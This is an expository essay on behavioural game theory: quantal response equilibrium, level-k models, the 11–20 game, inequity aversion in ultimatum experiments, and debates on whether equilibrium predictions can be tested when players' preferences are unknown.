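Rubinstein has since become more doubtful about what theorists achieve. In an interview with the University of Cambridge for his 2021–22 Marshall Lectures, he said he was proud that he had never pretended to be useful. In *A ninny, an idiot and an economic theorist*, Rubinstein (2026) retreats even from his 1991 position. He writes that for years he justified economic theory as a way of clarifying the concepts people use in thinking about social life. He thinks the classic work on rationality and repeated games probably did this, but he sees little of it in current theory. He is now comfortable only with the view that a model is a story, which readers should judge by qualities such as originality and beauty.

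The paper includes a story Rubinstein adapted from Chekhov. An employer has 17 excuses, each for cutting one ruble from the wages of Yulia, his children's governess. He can use them one at a time and stop whenever he likes. If she refuses a cut, she leaves with the wages agreed so far. Leaving costs her the equivalent of 8.5 rubles, and losing her costs him the equivalent of 100.

The employer solves the game by backward induction. With eight excuses left, Yulia would accept every cut, because losing 8 rubles is better than losing 8.5. With nine left, she would refuse the next cut, because accepting it would lead to a total loss of 9 rubles. He would therefore stop there. With 17 left, she should expect to lose 8 rubles before he stops, so she should accept. He confidently makes his first demand. Yulia says no, picks up a suitcase she has already packed, and remarks on how easy it is to outmanoeuvre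 a game theorist.

Rubinstein chose the ending, so the story is not evidence about how people bargain. But the formal game behind it shows how heavily the employer's reasoning depends on the exact number of excuses. With 18 on the list, accepting the first cut would cost Yulia 9 rubles in all, so she would refuse it and the employer should ask for nothing. Few people would expect one more excuse to make that difference in a real quarrel over wages. Rejecting that conclusion means giving up one of the game's assumptions, and the most doubtful is that an employer and a governess would both reason back through 17 or 18 demands before making the first move.

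## The case for replacing perfect reasoning with noisy or limited reasoning

Behavioural game theorists such as Colin Camerer, Charles Holt, Jacob Goeree, Thomas Palfrey and Vincent Crawford agree with Rubinstein that hardly anyone reasons back through 17 demands, but they think people depart from equilibrium in regular ways that a model can capture. In *Progress in Behavioral Game Theory*, Camerer (1997) proposed building such models by taking a game in which standard theory makes a bold prediction, thinking of plausible explanations if people behave differently, and extending the formal theory to include them.

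The recipe resembles the routine Crawford described, in which theorists adjust a model until it matches what they already know. It improves on that routine only if the new parts also work in games they were not designed for.

Nash equilibrium assumes that players hold correct beliefs about each other and respond perfectly to them. Quantal response equilibrium gives up perfect best responses but keeps correct beliefs. Level-k models do the reverse, and a recent concept called M equilibrium weakens both assumptions. Separately, Camerer wanted to change what players care about by adding social preferences, such as a taste for fairness.

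### Costly mistakes are rarer

Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey introduced quantal response equilibrium in 1995, borrowing an idea from the psychology of perception. People asked to pick the brighter of two lights rarely go wrong when the difference is large, but do little better than chance when it is tiny. In their model, players likewise make fewer mistakes when a mistake would reduce their payoff more.

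The most common version uses the logit formula. If options A and B have expected payoffs *a* and *b*, a player chooses A with probability

exp(λ*a*) / [exp(λ*a*) + exp(λ*b*)] = 1 / [1 + exp(−λ(*a* − *b*))].

The number λ is the player's precision. When it is zero, the player ignores payoffs and chooses each option half the time. As it grows, the chance of choosing the better option approaches 100%.

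In a game, expected payoffs depend on how often the other players err, so everyone's probabilities have to be consistent with everyone else's. In the 9-1 game, with *p* again the probability of Top and *q* that of Left, Top earns Row 10*q* − 1 more than Bottom, and Right earns Column 2*p* − 1 more than Left. With a precision of 1, the two conditions are

*p* = 1 / [1 + exp(−(10*q* − 1))] and *q* = 1 / [1 + exp(2*p* − 1)].

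The solution is *p* ≈ 0.89 and *q* ≈ 0.31. If Column plays Left 31% of the time, Top is worth about 2.8 to Row and Bottom about 0.7, a gap large enough that Row chooses Top 89% of the time. When Row does so, Left is worth about 0.1 to Column and Right about 0.9. This gap is smaller, so Column still plays Left 31% of the time.

| Precision (λ) | Row plays Top | Column plays Left |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
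| 0.5 | 83% | 42% |
| 1 | 89% | 31% |
| 5 | 70% | 12% |
| 10 | 61% | 10% |
| 100 | 51% | 10% |
| Nash equilibrium | 50% | 10% |

As precision increases, Row's probability of playing Top rises and then falls. It rises at first because a little precision is enough for Row to notice the prize of 9. It falls only when precision is much higher, because Column then avoids Left so reliably that Top loses its advantage.

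The model therefore predicts that a bigger prize makes Row play Top more often, which matches common sense but contradicts Nash equilibrium. In Goeree and Holt's game with the raised prize, the logit formula correctly predicts the direction of the effect for both players, but not its size for Row. If both players have the same precision, the formula predicts that Row plays Top at most about 85% of the time, whatever the value of λ, compared with the 96% observed.

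Small errors can also add up to a large departure from Nash equilibrium, because each player responds to the others' errors. In some versions of the traveller's dilemma, Nash equilibrium predicts that players will choose the lowest possible price, while logit equilibrium predicts that almost all choices will be near the highest.

### Waiting for someone else to volunteer

The volunteer's dilemma is a more demanding test. Everyone in a group receives 0.8 if at least one member volunteers, and each volunteer pays 0.2. In the mixed Nash equilibrium, volunteering and not volunteering must have the same expected payoff, which requires a 25% chance that none of the *other* members volunteers. In a group of three, each member then volunteers half the time, and nobody volunteers in 12.5% of groups. In a group of twelve, members volunteer so rarely that this figure rises to 22%. Nash equilibrium thus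 predicts that larger groups will more often have no volunteer.

Quantal response equilibrium predicts the opposite for large groups. Volunteering needlessly costs only 0.2, so at any fixed precision some people will make that mistake however large the group is. In a large enough group, someone almost certainly volunteers. At a precision of 11, for example, the predicted share of groups with no volunteer falls from 12.5% for groups of three to 7% for groups of twelve.

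In an experiment by Goeree, Holt and a colleague, groups without a volunteer became steadily rarer as group size rose from 3 to 12. The researchers point out that the model could not have fitted a failure rate that kept rising with group size at any finite precision. The result is better evidence for the model than a close fit to one game, because it could have contradicted the model.

### Players who stop after a few steps

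Level-k models, which Dale Stahl, Paul Wilson and Rosemarie Nagel introduced in the mid-1990s, assume that people choose the best response to overly simple beliefs about other players. A level-0 player does not think about the others and usually chooses at random. A level-1 player chooses the best response to level 0, a level-2 player to level 1, and so on.

In the 9-1 game, a level-1 Row player expects Left half the time and chooses Top, which is worth 4.5 on average, compared with 0.5 for Bottom. A level-1 Column player expects Top half the time and is indifferent between Left and Right. A level-2 Row player therefore also chooses Top, while a level-2 Column player expects Top and chooses Right. If most people are at level 1 or 2, nearly all Row players choose Top and most Column players choose Right, as in Goeree and Holt's experiment.

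Camerer, Teck-Hua Ho and Juin-Kuan Chong proposed a variant in 2004, the cognitive hierarchy model. In it, a level-2 player knows that some people are at level 0 and others at level 1, and responds to the mixture. More generally, players at each level know the relative numbers at every lower level but think nobody reasons as far as they do. The levels follow a Poisson distribution, in which the share of people at level *k* is

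exp(−τ) τ^*k* / *k*!

where *k*! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to *k* (and 1 when *k* is 0). The whole distribution depends on τ, the average level. If τ is 2.36, about 9% of people are at level 0, 22% at level 1, 26% at level 2, 21% at level 3, 12% at level 4 and 9% higher still.

In most games, a person's level of reasoning is hard to identify because different ways of thinking can lead to the same choice. *The 11–20 Money Request Game* (Arad and Rubinstein, 2012) reduces this problem with a game in which two players each ask for a whole number of shekels from 11 to 20. Both receive what they ask for, and a player who asks for exactly one shekel less than the other receives 20 more. The obvious starting point is 20. Someone who expects the other player to ask for 20 should ask for 19, someone who expects 19 should ask for 18, and so on, so each request from 19 downwards corresponds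 to a number of steps of reasoning.

Asking for 20 always pays exactly 20 shekels, because it can never win the bonus. In equilibrium, any other request that players use must also be worth 20 on average. Asking for 19 is worth 19 plus 20 times the chance that the other player asks for 20, so that chance must be 5%. The same reasoning gives a 10% chance for 19, 15% for 18, 20% for 17 and 25% for 16. The remaining 25% goes to 15, and nobody asks for less.

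| Amount requested | Equilibrium | Observed (108 students) |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5% | 6% |
| 19 | 10% | 12% |
| 18 | 15% | 30% |
| 17 | 20% | 32% |
| 16 | 25% | 6% |
| 15 | 25% | 1% |
| 11–14 | 0% | 13% |

The participants were economics students at Tel Aviv University who had not studied game theory. In equilibrium, half of the choices would be 15 or 16, but only 7% of the students chose those numbers. About three quarters chose 17, 18 or 19. The students learned only after choosing that they had to explain their choices. Almost all of those who chose 18 or 19 described reasoning in steps, as did 77% of those who chose 17. Many of those who chose 16 or below said they had guessed.

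Stopping after three steps was also profitable. Against the observed choices, asking for 17 earned 23 shekels on average, compared with 22.4 for 16 and between 20 and 20.4 for 18, 19 or 20. A student who chose 17 may have been able to reason further but rightly doubted that many others would. Arad and Rubinstein infer that people stop because they don't expect others to go beyond two steps, so the "level" measures beliefs about others as well as reasoning ability.

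The models do not fit perfectly. Arad and Rubinstein's preferred estimate puts 5% of reasoners at level 0, 13% at level 1, 39% at level 2 and 43% at level 3, but it treats 32% of all choices as random noise. The cognitive hierarchy model fits best with an average level of 2.36, but if its level-0 players choose at random, it predicts that about 23% of people ask for 19, nearly twice as many as did.

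### Predicting an order instead of exact frequencies

Goeree and Philippos Louis proposed M equilibrium in 2018 to avoid choosing a formula for errors or a distribution of levels. It requires players to choose one action more often than another if they believe its expected payoff is higher. Players may misjudge how often others choose each action, but they must rank their own actions in the same order as they would if they knew the true frequencies.

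In the 9-1 game, Top pays Row more than Bottom whenever Column plays Left more than 10% of the time. If Row plays Top more than half the time, Row must believe that the probability of Left is above 10%, and the actual probability must be above 10% too. The two can still differ, so Row could believe 60% when the truth is 30%. Column should play Left less than half the time if Top is more likely than Bottom. The other cases lead to contradictions, so M equilibrium predicts that Row plays Top more than half the time and Column plays Left between 10% and 50% of the time. This region covers 20% of all possible combinations of the two probabilities, and the Nash equilibrium lies at its corner.

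The two-person team game has two such regions. In one, both workers choose high effort more than 60% of the time, and in the other, both do so less than half the time. Together they cover 41% of the possibilities. M equilibrium has no parameter to adjust after seeing the data, but it doesn't distinguish a game where Row plays Top 55% of the time from one where Row does so 95% of the time.

### Errors that can explain anything

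Quantal response equilibrium became popular because it fitted experiments well. Friedman and Mauersberger say it is often the benchmark for other models. Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok (2007), in *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium*, asked how much a good fit proves. The general theory adds a random error to each action's payoff and assumes that players choose the action with the highest total. It does not specify how the errors are distributed, and the logit formula is only one possibility.

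Suppose someone chooses between an option worth 1 and an option worth 2. They always value the better option correctly, but they overrate the worse one by 2 in 90% of cases and underrate it by 18 in the other 10%. Their errors average zero, since 0.9 × 2 = 0.1 × 18, but they choose the worse option 90% of the time. A theorist could produce any other percentage by changing the numbers.

Haile and colleagues proved that the same construction works in every game where players choose once and simultaneously. As long as every action occurs sometimes, some set of errors makes any observed frequencies a quantal response equilibrium. This remains true if the errors must average zero and be independent of one another, as in the example, and also if they must all have the same distribution but may be correlated. A good fit in a single game therefore proves nothing on its own, however many people played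 it.

The result also makes it harder to distinguish changing the equilibrium concept from changing the game. If each player's errors are bonuses or penalties that only that player knows, a quantal response equilibrium is an ordinary equilibrium of a game with different payoffs, so a theory that allows any errors is as flexible as one that allows any payoffs.

Haile and colleagues did not present this as a refutation. They wanted researchers to test the theory with restrictions on the errors that they could defend. In reply, Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2005), in *Regular Quantal Response Equilibrium*, proposed four restrictions on how players respond to payoffs:

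- Players choose every action with some positive probability.
- Small changes in payoffs do not cause jumps in behaviour.
- Raising the expected payoff of an action, with the others unchanged, makes players choose it more often.
- Players choose actions with higher expected payoffs more often than actions with lower ones.

The worse-option example violates the last restriction. Nearly all applications satisfy it by assuming that errors are independent and also have the same distribution.

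In the 9-1 game, these restrictions allow the same 20% of outcomes as M equilibrium. In a similar game of their own, Goeree and colleagues found that the restrictions allow one sixth of outcomes. With a prize of 1, the restrictions allow only the even split. They also imply that Row must play Top more often as the prize rises, so an experiment in which Row players ignored the prize would count against the theory.

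The reply rebuts the claim that quantal response equilibrium can fit anything, but some games still test the theory weakly. In the prisoner's dilemma, the restrictions allow any rate of cooperation below 50%. Haile and colleagues also examined a game with three actions per player from McKelvey and Palfrey's original paper. One action was so risky that players would avoid it unless they were choosing almost at random. Varying the logit model's single precision parameter could produce almost any split between the other two actions, provided the Nash action was at least as common as the other.

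Giving each player a separate precision makes the model even more flexible. In games like the 9-1 game, two precisions can reproduce any pair of frequencies within the permitted region. The model can then perfectly fit the result of Goeree and Holt's game with the raised prize, but the fit is uninformative.

Researchers have rejected restricted versions of quantal response equilibrium. Haile and colleagues cite a 2003 paper in which Goeree, Holt and Palfrey used data from a matching game to reject the version with independent, identically distributed errors, then fitted the data by adding risk aversion. Critics complain about this kind of repair in standard game theory. The addition had some outside support, because the paper's estimates of risk aversion were about the same size as estimates from auctions.

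### Whether precision carries over

A theorist who estimates precision in one game and uses that estimate to predict play in another has no free parameter left to fit to the second game. Researchers seem to vary in whether they do this. Haile and colleagues wrote in 2007 that researchers typically estimated a new precision for each set of payoffs, while Goeree and colleagues wrote in 2018 that using the same model across treatments was the norm.

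Goeree and colleagues give an example in which the same precision fits two games well. In a prisoner's dilemma that Russell Cooper and colleagues ran with changing partners, a precision of 0.4 implies 22% cooperation, and participants cooperated 20–25% of the time in later rounds. Cooper's team also ran a version of the meeting game in which a player earned 6 for meeting at their own favourite place and 2 for meeting at the other player's. A precision of 0.4 implies that players go to the other's favourite 39% of the time, while the mixed Nash equilibrium implies 25%. Participants did so 37% of the time. The example doesn't show that anyone could have known the precision beforehand, and Goeree and colleagues see no general reason to expect a precision to carry over to an experiment with different participants and payment rules.

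Other evidence for a fixed distribution of errors is mixed. A single distribution explained how behaviour changed with the payoffs in a 1999 experiment on the traveller's dilemma. But Goeree, Holt and Palfrey formally tested the assumption in a later study of auctions and rejected it. Camerer, Ho and Chong found that a fixed distribution predicted poorly across the games they analysed, and several studies found that the best-fitting distribution changes as players gain experience.

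The logit model has particular trouble with the size of the stakes. In its formula, multiplying every payoff by ten has the same effect as multiplying precision by ten. In the 9-1 game, a player with a precision of 1 should therefore play Top 89% of the time at the original payoffs but 61% of the time when all payoffs are ten times as large. McKelvey and colleagues looked for such effects in similar games and found little support for them. Their model fitted significantly better when they let players differ in precision.

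Goeree and colleagues offer another formula, whose predictions stay the same when all payoffs are multiplied by the same amount. It has fitted better in lottery experiments with stakes ranging from a few dollars to several hundred. But being able to choose the formula after seeing how people respond to stakes gives a theorist another way to fit the data. Goeree, Holt and colleagues, in *Rank-dependent choice equilibrium*, acknowledge that there are infinitely many possible formulas. Like M equilibrium, their solution predicts a set of outcomes instead of a single point.

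### Whether people keep the same level

Level-k models are also flexible, because changing the assumed behaviour of level-0 players changes the prediction for every higher level. Crawford and Nagore Iriberri applied such a model to the hide-and-seek game that Rubinstein had studied, and their best fit had many players at levels 3 and 4. Arad and Rubinstein cite a later study by Stefan Penczynski that casts doubt on this interpretation. He analysed the arguments players gave in the same game and found that players had no common starting point and seldom reasoned more than two steps beyond their own.

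Computer scientists have taken this flexibility further with GameNet, a neural network that predicts people's choices in games and learns its level-0 behaviour from data. d'Eon, Murad and colleagues (2025) proved in *ElementaryNet* that GameNet's supposedly unthinking level-0 players could anticipate an opponent's move and respond to it. They built a version whose level-0 players cannot do this, and it predicted just as well once higher-level players were included. Level 0 can therefore keep its original meaning without any loss of accuracy, but a model's good fit does not show that its level-0 players are unthinking.

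Even with an obvious starting point, the distribution of levels can shift sharply. Arad and Rubinstein ran a second version of their game in which a player who asked for 20 also won the bonus if the other asked for 11. This changed neither the equilibrium nor the level-k prediction for each level, but the share of students asking for 19 rose from 12% to 47%, while the share asking for 17 fell from 32% to 10%. In a third version, every request below 20 cost the same three shekels, so going another step cost nothing extra, and 40% chose 19 while 9% chose 17. Very few people went beyond three steps in any version, but anyone who used the original distribution to predict the other two would have badly overestimated how far people reason.

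Another experiment, in which workers could pay to reveal their productivity, also found that levels 2 and 3 were the most common, but classified about a quarter of players as level 4 or above. Friedman (2019) found that the bias in people's beliefs depended on their role, even though everyone saw and played the same games. Players whose own payoffs were more asymmetric reasoned with more sophistication. A person's level therefore depends partly on the situation.

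Lindner and Sutter (2013), in *Level-k reasoning and time pressure in the 11–20 money request game*, found that players still reasoned shallowly when they repeated the game, with little learning at best. This is some evidence against the view that experienced players reach equilibrium, though a player whose opponents ask mostly for 17 and 18 has little reason to learn the equilibrium frequencies. Time pressure brought choices closer to equilibrium, but Lindner and Sutter suspect that this was a coincidence, because hurried players may have been less drawn to high numbers.

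Manning and Horton's *General Social Agents* (2026) tested much more widely whether the models carry over to new games, using people's play in 1,500 games derived from the 11–20 game. AI agents built to imitate different levels of reasoning gave people's actual choices 1.48 times as much probability as the cognitive hierarchy model did, and 1.38 times as much as Nash equilibrium did. The cognitive hierarchy model thus had no evident advantage over equilibrium, even though Arad and Rubinstein had designed the original game to bring out reasoning in steps.

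## Whether equilibrium can be tested when players' preferences are hidden

Level-k models and quantal response equilibrium explain failed predictions by how people reason or what they believe. But predictions can also fail when people reason well, because the experimenter has described the game wrongly. The experimenter decides how much money each outcome pays, while Nash equilibrium depends on everything the players care about, which may include fairness, gratitude and revenge. When someone turns down money, either the theory or the experimenter's description of the payoffs may be wrong.

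Weibull (2000), in *Testing game theory*, calls the rules and monetary payoffs a "game protocol", which becomes a game only when the theorist adds the players' preferences over everything that could happen. In his view, most experimenters who report violations of equilibrium have specified the protocol carefully but only assumed the preferences.

### Offers and refusals in the ultimatum game

Much of the dispute concerns the ultimatum game, in which the responder can accept the proposer's division of the money or leave both with nothing. If both players care only about their own money, subgame perfect equilibrium predicts that the proposer will make a tiny offer and the responder will accept it.

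In 1982, Werner Güth, Rolf Schmittberger and Bernd Schwarze published the pioneering ultimatum game experiment, in which German participants divided between 4 and 10 marks. Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt compared it with later experiments in their 1999 article, *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation*. Across the studies for which they had full figures, 71% of 875 offers gave the responder between 40% and 50% of the money, and fewer than 4% gave less than a fifth. Hardly anyone offered more than half. Responders often rejected low offers, and the lower the offer, the more likely they were to reject it.

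Three teams also tested whether people would behave more selfishly when more money was at stake.

| Country and sum to divide | Offers of 40–50% | Offers below 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Germany, 4–10 marks (1982) | 61% | 8% |
| United States, $10 | 83% | 0% |
| United States, $100 | 74% | 4% |
| Indonesia, 40,000 rupiah | 66% | 0% |
| Indonesia, 200,000 rupiah | 57% | 5% |
| Slovakia, 60 koruna | 75% | 0.4% (below 25%) |
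| Slovakia, 1,500 koruna | 69% | 8% (below 25%) |

The larger sum in Indonesia equalled three months' income for the participants. In all three countries, raising the stakes reduced the share of near-equal offers by six to nine percentage points and produced a few more low offers. These changes are small, though they move towards the prediction for selfish players, and only about three people in total made the low offers in the American and Indonesian high-stakes games.

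### Writing fairness into the payoffs

Fehr and Schmidt proposed that some people dislike unequal outcomes, especially when they are the ones who get less. For two players, they wrote a player's payoff as

*U* = *x* − α × max(*y* − *x*, 0) − β × max(*x* − *y*, 0),

where *x* is the player's own money and *y* is the other player's. The number α measures how much the player minds being behind, and β how much they mind being ahead. They assumed that β is at least zero, less than 1 and no larger than α.

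Suppose a proposer with $10 offers $2 to a responder whose α is 1. Accepting leaves the responder $6 behind the proposer, so it is worth 2 − 1 × 6 = −4. Rejecting leaves both with nothing, which is worth 0, so the responder's best response is to reject. A responder with an α of 0.2 would value the same offer at 2 − 0.2 × 6 = 0.8 and accept it. In general, a responder accepts any share larger than α/(1 + 2α). This threshold is a third when α is 1, and it never reaches a half, so nobody rejects an equal split.

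Giving up one dollar closes the gap by two, so a proposer with β above 0.5 would do it even with no risk of rejection. Other proposers give only as much as they need to, given that risk.

Players still choose best responses and the outcome is still subgame perfect, but the prediction now includes generous offers and refusals of small ones. As with the incumbent who enjoys punishing rivals, the added preferences need support from behaviour in other settings.

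Fehr and Schmidt's best support comes from the 1991 auction with nine buyers, which Roth and his colleagues ran in four countries. Participants there shared much more evenly in the ultimatum game than in the auction, and the formula accounts for both results. A responder in the ultimatum game can enforce equality by rejecting an offer, but a buyer who bids low in the auction only lets someone else win. Since the outcome will be unequal either way, even a buyer who hates inequality does better by outbidding the others. This prediction holds for all permitted values of α and β, so it doesn't depend on adjusting them to fit the data.

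Fehr and Schmidt also suggested a variation that could count against their model. In it, the responder could choose any offer, and the chosen proposer could then withdraw, destroying the whole surplus. If people care only about money, this option changes nothing. But if some proposers dislike inequality, a responder may prefer an offer of half to a higher one, because a proposer who has promised away nearly everything might withdraw.

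### The dispute over the parameters

To predict numbers as well as general patterns, Fehr and Schmidt had to specify how common each degree of inequity aversion is. The first three columns below show the distribution they chose, and the last is calculated from the formula.

| Share of people | α | β | Rejects offers below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| 30% | 0.5 | 0.25 | 25% |
| 30% | 1 | 0.6 | 33% |
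| 10% | 4 | 0.6 | 44% |

A selfish proposer facing this population should offer a third. Nine in ten responders would accept, so the proposer would average 0.9 × 2/3 = 60% of the money, compared with 45% from offering a quarter and 56% from an offer everyone would accept. Proposers with a β of 0.25 should offer 44%, and those with a β of 0.6 should offer half. So 70% of offers should lie between 40% and 50%, very close to the 71% in the data. Fehr and Schmidt chose the distribution to be consistent with ultimatum experiments, so this match doesn't test their model. They tested it by applying the same distribution to other games.

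An offer of half shows only that a proposer's β is at least 0.5, yet Fehr and Schmidt gave everyone in this group a β of 0.6. Avner Shaked argued that they had looked at the other games before choosing that value. In *On the Explanatory Value of Inequity Aversion Theory* (2006), he pointed out that their explanation of one further experiment works only if enough people have a β below 0.83, and their explanation of another works only if everyone in the group has a β of at least 0.6.

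The second of these was a public-good game, in which each player can pay into a common fund. Each payment benefits the group by more than its amount but returns less than that to the payer. Players could also pay to punish one another, and about 80% contributed everything. Fehr and Schmidt's explanation required some people to have both a high α and a high β. Ultimatum data could not show that such people exist unless the same person had played both roles, and Shaked found no such individual data in their article. He also noted that their distribution implies that nearly everyone contributes nothing in games without punishment, whereas only about 73% of players contributed nothing.

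Ken Binmore joined the criticism in *Experimental economics* (Binmore and Shaked, 2010), which used inequity aversion as a case study in how the field should tighten its methods. By then Fehr and Schmidt had published three more papers, on employment contracts, that used a different distribution of preferences. They now assumed that 60% of people were selfish and the other 40% had an α of 2 and a β of 0.6. Binmore and Shaked complained that Fehr and Schmidt "feel free to change the parameters" whenever new data required it.

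Fehr and Schmidt (2009), in *On Inequity Aversion*, replied before the critique appeared in print. They said they had never claimed that the ultimatum data pointed to a single distribution, and that they had called the exercise "rather crude" in their 1999 article. All three contract papers used the same second distribution, which Fehr and Schmidt had adopted because games with four types of people were too tedious to solve. They also said the contract experiments were never meant to test the theory. They had used the theory to understand why contracts that let the employer add a voluntary bonus afterwards did so much better than contracts with a generous wage in advance. The model implies this ranking under any distribution of preferences.

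The simplification causes problems in the ultimatum game, however. Under the original distribution, 70% of responders would reject an offer of 20%, but under the simplified one only 40% would. The simplified distribution also implies that a selfish proposer does equally well by offering 40%, which everyone accepts, or almost nothing, which 60% accept, yet hardly any real proposers offer so little.

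In a rejoinder in *Experimental Economics*, Binmore and Shaked said that neither this reply nor one by two other economists had disputed any of their factual claims. They accepted that social preferences are real. Their criticism seriously weakens the numerical fits, since data that helped to choose a parameter cannot also confirm it, but it doesn't affect results that hold for every parameter value, such as the one about auctions.

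### Fair offers from selfish players

Binmore's explanation of fair offers keeps money as the payoff but drops subgame perfection. *Ken Binmore* (Andreozzi, 2022) illustrates it with a version of the ultimatum game in which a proposer with €4 offers either €2 or €1, and responders can reject only the €1 offer. Suppose 90% of proposers offer €2 and 90% of responders would reject €1. A proposer who switches to the low offer earns €3 one time in ten, or 30 cents on average, instead of €2. A responder who rejects low offers loses €1 one time in ten, or 10 cents on average.

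Proposers therefore have a much stronger reason to learn to make fair offers than responders have to learn to accept low ones. As low offers disappear, responders no longer lose money by being willing to reject them. Equal offers can then persist, provided at least a third of responders would reject €1, even though nobody in the model cares about fairness. This outcome is a Nash equilibrium, but refinement theorists would discard it because it depends on an empty threat.

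Fehr and Schmidt objected that this approach can explain too much. Every division of the money is a Nash equilibrium outcome of the ultimatum game, so a theorist who can choose a social norm after seeing the results can explain any division. Their own model at least rules out offers of more than half.

Declining cooperation over time also has more than one possible explanation. Binmore and Shaked point out that slightly under half of inexperienced participants defect in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, but about 90% do after some ten trials, which looks like people unlearning habits they brought to the laboratory. But Fehr and Schmidt showed that in a public-good game, a few selfish players can be enough to make everyone stop contributing, including those who would gladly contribute if others did.

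### Asking people what they want

Weibull thinks that experimenters should measure preferences before they test an equilibrium concept. He uses a small ultimatum protocol in which the proposer either splits the money 50/50, which the responder has to accept, or proposes 90/10, which the responder may reject. The standard prediction is that the proposer chooses 90/10 and the responder accepts. It rests on five assumptions:

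- The responder prefers 10 to nothing.
- The responder acts on that preference.
- The proposer knows both of these things, or thinks them likely enough.
- The proposer prefers an accepted 90/10 split to an equal one.
- The proposer acts on what they know and prefer.

A proposer who chooses 50/50 shows only that at least one of the five assumptions is false. If the responder would rather reject an offer of 10 than accept it, and the proposer knows this, then 50/50 is the subgame perfect outcome, and observing it supports the theory. The game can end in a 50/50 split, an accepted offer of 10 or a rejected offer of 10. Each player can rank these three endings in six ways without ties, so the same rules and payments are consistent with 36 different games.

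Researchers can ask people to rank a game's possible outcomes, but people who expect their opponents to see the answers have a reason to lie. A responder, for example, could gain by claiming to hate low offers. Weibull suggests having each participant play against computer programs that act on the other participants' stated preferences. Nobody could then influence an opponent by misreporting, although people may feel differently about unfair treatment from a computer.

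The problem is harder if people's preferences depend on each other's. Someone may want to share with a generous person but not with a selfish one. Weibull imagines a younger sibling who always wants to rank the outcomes as the older one does, while the older one always wants to rank them differently. No pair of rankings fits both wishes, so a theorist has no game to apply Nash equilibrium to. Weibull doesn't expect such dependence in most economic situations, and he considers the ultimatum game one of the worst cases.

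Weibull conjectured that once everyone's preferences were known, the vast majority would play the subgame perfect equilibrium in games as simple as this one. He expected violations to remain fairly common in slightly more complex games.

### When the same money is worth different amounts

Even a careful ranking of money outcomes may not capture players' preferences, because people also care how an outcome came about. Weibull cites an experiment by Armin Falk and colleagues that used a small ultimatum protocol much like his own. They found that responders' willingness to reject an offer depended on what else the proposer could have chosen. Applied to Weibull's example, this means more people would accept 10 out of 100 if the proposer's only alternative was to offer nothing than if the only alternative was an equal split.

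In another experiment, Nelson (2002) compared an ordinary ultimatum game over $20 with a version in which the proposer could offer at most $4. Everyone played both roles in both versions, and responders stated in advance how they would answer each offer. An offer of $4 is stingy in the ordinary game but the most generous one possible in the restricted version. *Inequality Aversion vs Fairness* (Dean, 2017) lists this among the results showing that responders react to what the proposer could have offered. Fehr and Schmidt's formula cannot explain this, because a $16–$4 split gives the responder the same payoff in both versions. They had acknowledged in 1999 that intentions matter, but said they left them out to keep the model usable in games with many players.

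The philosopher Francesco Guala argues in *Has game theory been refuted?* (2006) that evidence of this kind is the true refutation of game theory. In his view, the theory as people commonly understand it assumes consequentialism, the claim that people value an outcome for what it contains and not for how it came about, and experiments from around 2000 showed this claim to be false. A theorist who assumes consequentialism can allow for any amount of generosity or envy, but not for a responder who values the same split differently because the proposer had other options. Guala rejects three common opinions: that the standard ultimatum and prisoner's dilemma results had refuted the theory long before, that theorists can accommodate any choice by adjusting preferences, and that the theory is pure mathematics which no observation could contradict.

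Weibull draws the milder conclusion that backward induction still works if the theorist first measures preferences over the whole game. The formal theory attaches payoffs to a complete course of play, so the same amount of money can give a player different payoffs after different histories. But the theorist can no longer study the responder's decision in isolation, or assume that the responder's payoffs stay the same when the experimenter changes the proposer's alternatives.

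That concession saves the mathematics but greatly limits what the theory can predict. If changing an option that nobody takes can change the payoffs, a theorist cannot use preferences measured in one game to predict what people will do in the next. Guala's verdict is convincing against anyone who uses the theory to make such predictions. In a later article, *Esperimenti paradigmatici*, Guala concludes that the ultimatum game was never a good test of economic theory, whatever its inventors intended, and that researchers now use it mainly to observe unusual preferences and local norms.

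### Whether any choice could count against the theory

The economist Geoffrey Hodgson doubts that measuring preferences can make the theory testable. His *On the Limits of Rational Choice Theory* (2012) distinguishes the claim that people maximise stated rewards, such as money, from the claim that they maximise utility. Experiments have refuted the first claim but cannot refute the second, because nobody can observe utility.

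Suppose someone takes $10 for certain over a 2% chance of $1,000, which is worth $20 on average. They have not maximised expected money, but a theorist can say that they dislike risk. The theorist can also explain inconsistent choices. If someone prefers X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X, the theorist can say that Z was slightly different the second time, since something in the surroundings always changes. Hodgson adds that the claim that people maximise utility is still not a tautology, because people might not maximise anything. But no evidence could show the claim to be false, and a theory that fits every choice explains little about any particular one.

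His argument holds for utility maximisation alone, but Nash equilibrium also requires players to have correct beliefs about one another. An experimenter can also assume in advance that the ranking a participant gives at the start of a session still holds a little later, and then the prediction can fail. A defender could always reply that the participant's tastes had changed in the meantime, but a defender who says this after every failure is no longer making predictions.

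### Experiments that measure preferences first

Several researchers have since done roughly what Weibull asked for. In 2011 Healy measured how people valued possible divisions of money, then had them play two-player games in which each player had two actions. Participants correctly predicted how their opponent ranked the four outcomes in only 64% of games, and Healy concluded that these errors were the main reason equilibrium failed.

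If players miss equilibrium because they don't know each other's preferences, revealing those preferences should help. In *Does mutual knowledge of preferences lead to more Nash equilibrium play?*, Brunner, Kauffeldt and Rau (2021) showed some participants their opponents' preferences and withheld them from others. According to figures in Wolff's (2025) *Predicting voluntary contributions by "revealed-preference Nash-equilibrium"*, the information raised the share of equilibrium choices from 42–47% to 51–52%. The increase was statistically significant, but choosing at random would have produced 50%. Most of the failure therefore remained even when participants were shown their opponents' measured preferences.

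Rau (2021), in *Equilibrium play in preference games*, used some of the same data and found that the measured preferences at least predict play better than money does. Equilibrium play was significantly more frequent when Rau worked out the equilibria from participants' own rankings.

Wolff reports much greater success with public-good games that people play only once. He asks participants how much they would contribute in response to each possible contribution by the others, and treats the answers as best responses. An equilibrium is then a set of contributions in which everyone gives what they said they would give in response to the others' contributions.

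In his illustration, two players can each contribute 0, 1 or 2. Half the population match whatever the other player gives. A quarter are free-riders, who always give nothing, and the remaining quarter match the other player but never give more than 1. Two full matchers have three equilibria, and Wolff assumes they reach the one best for both, where each gives 2. When a partial matcher is paired with a full matcher or another partial matcher, both players give 1. Anyone paired with a free-rider gives nothing. Averaged over all pairings, 25% of people should give 2, about 31% should give 1 and about 44% should give nothing.

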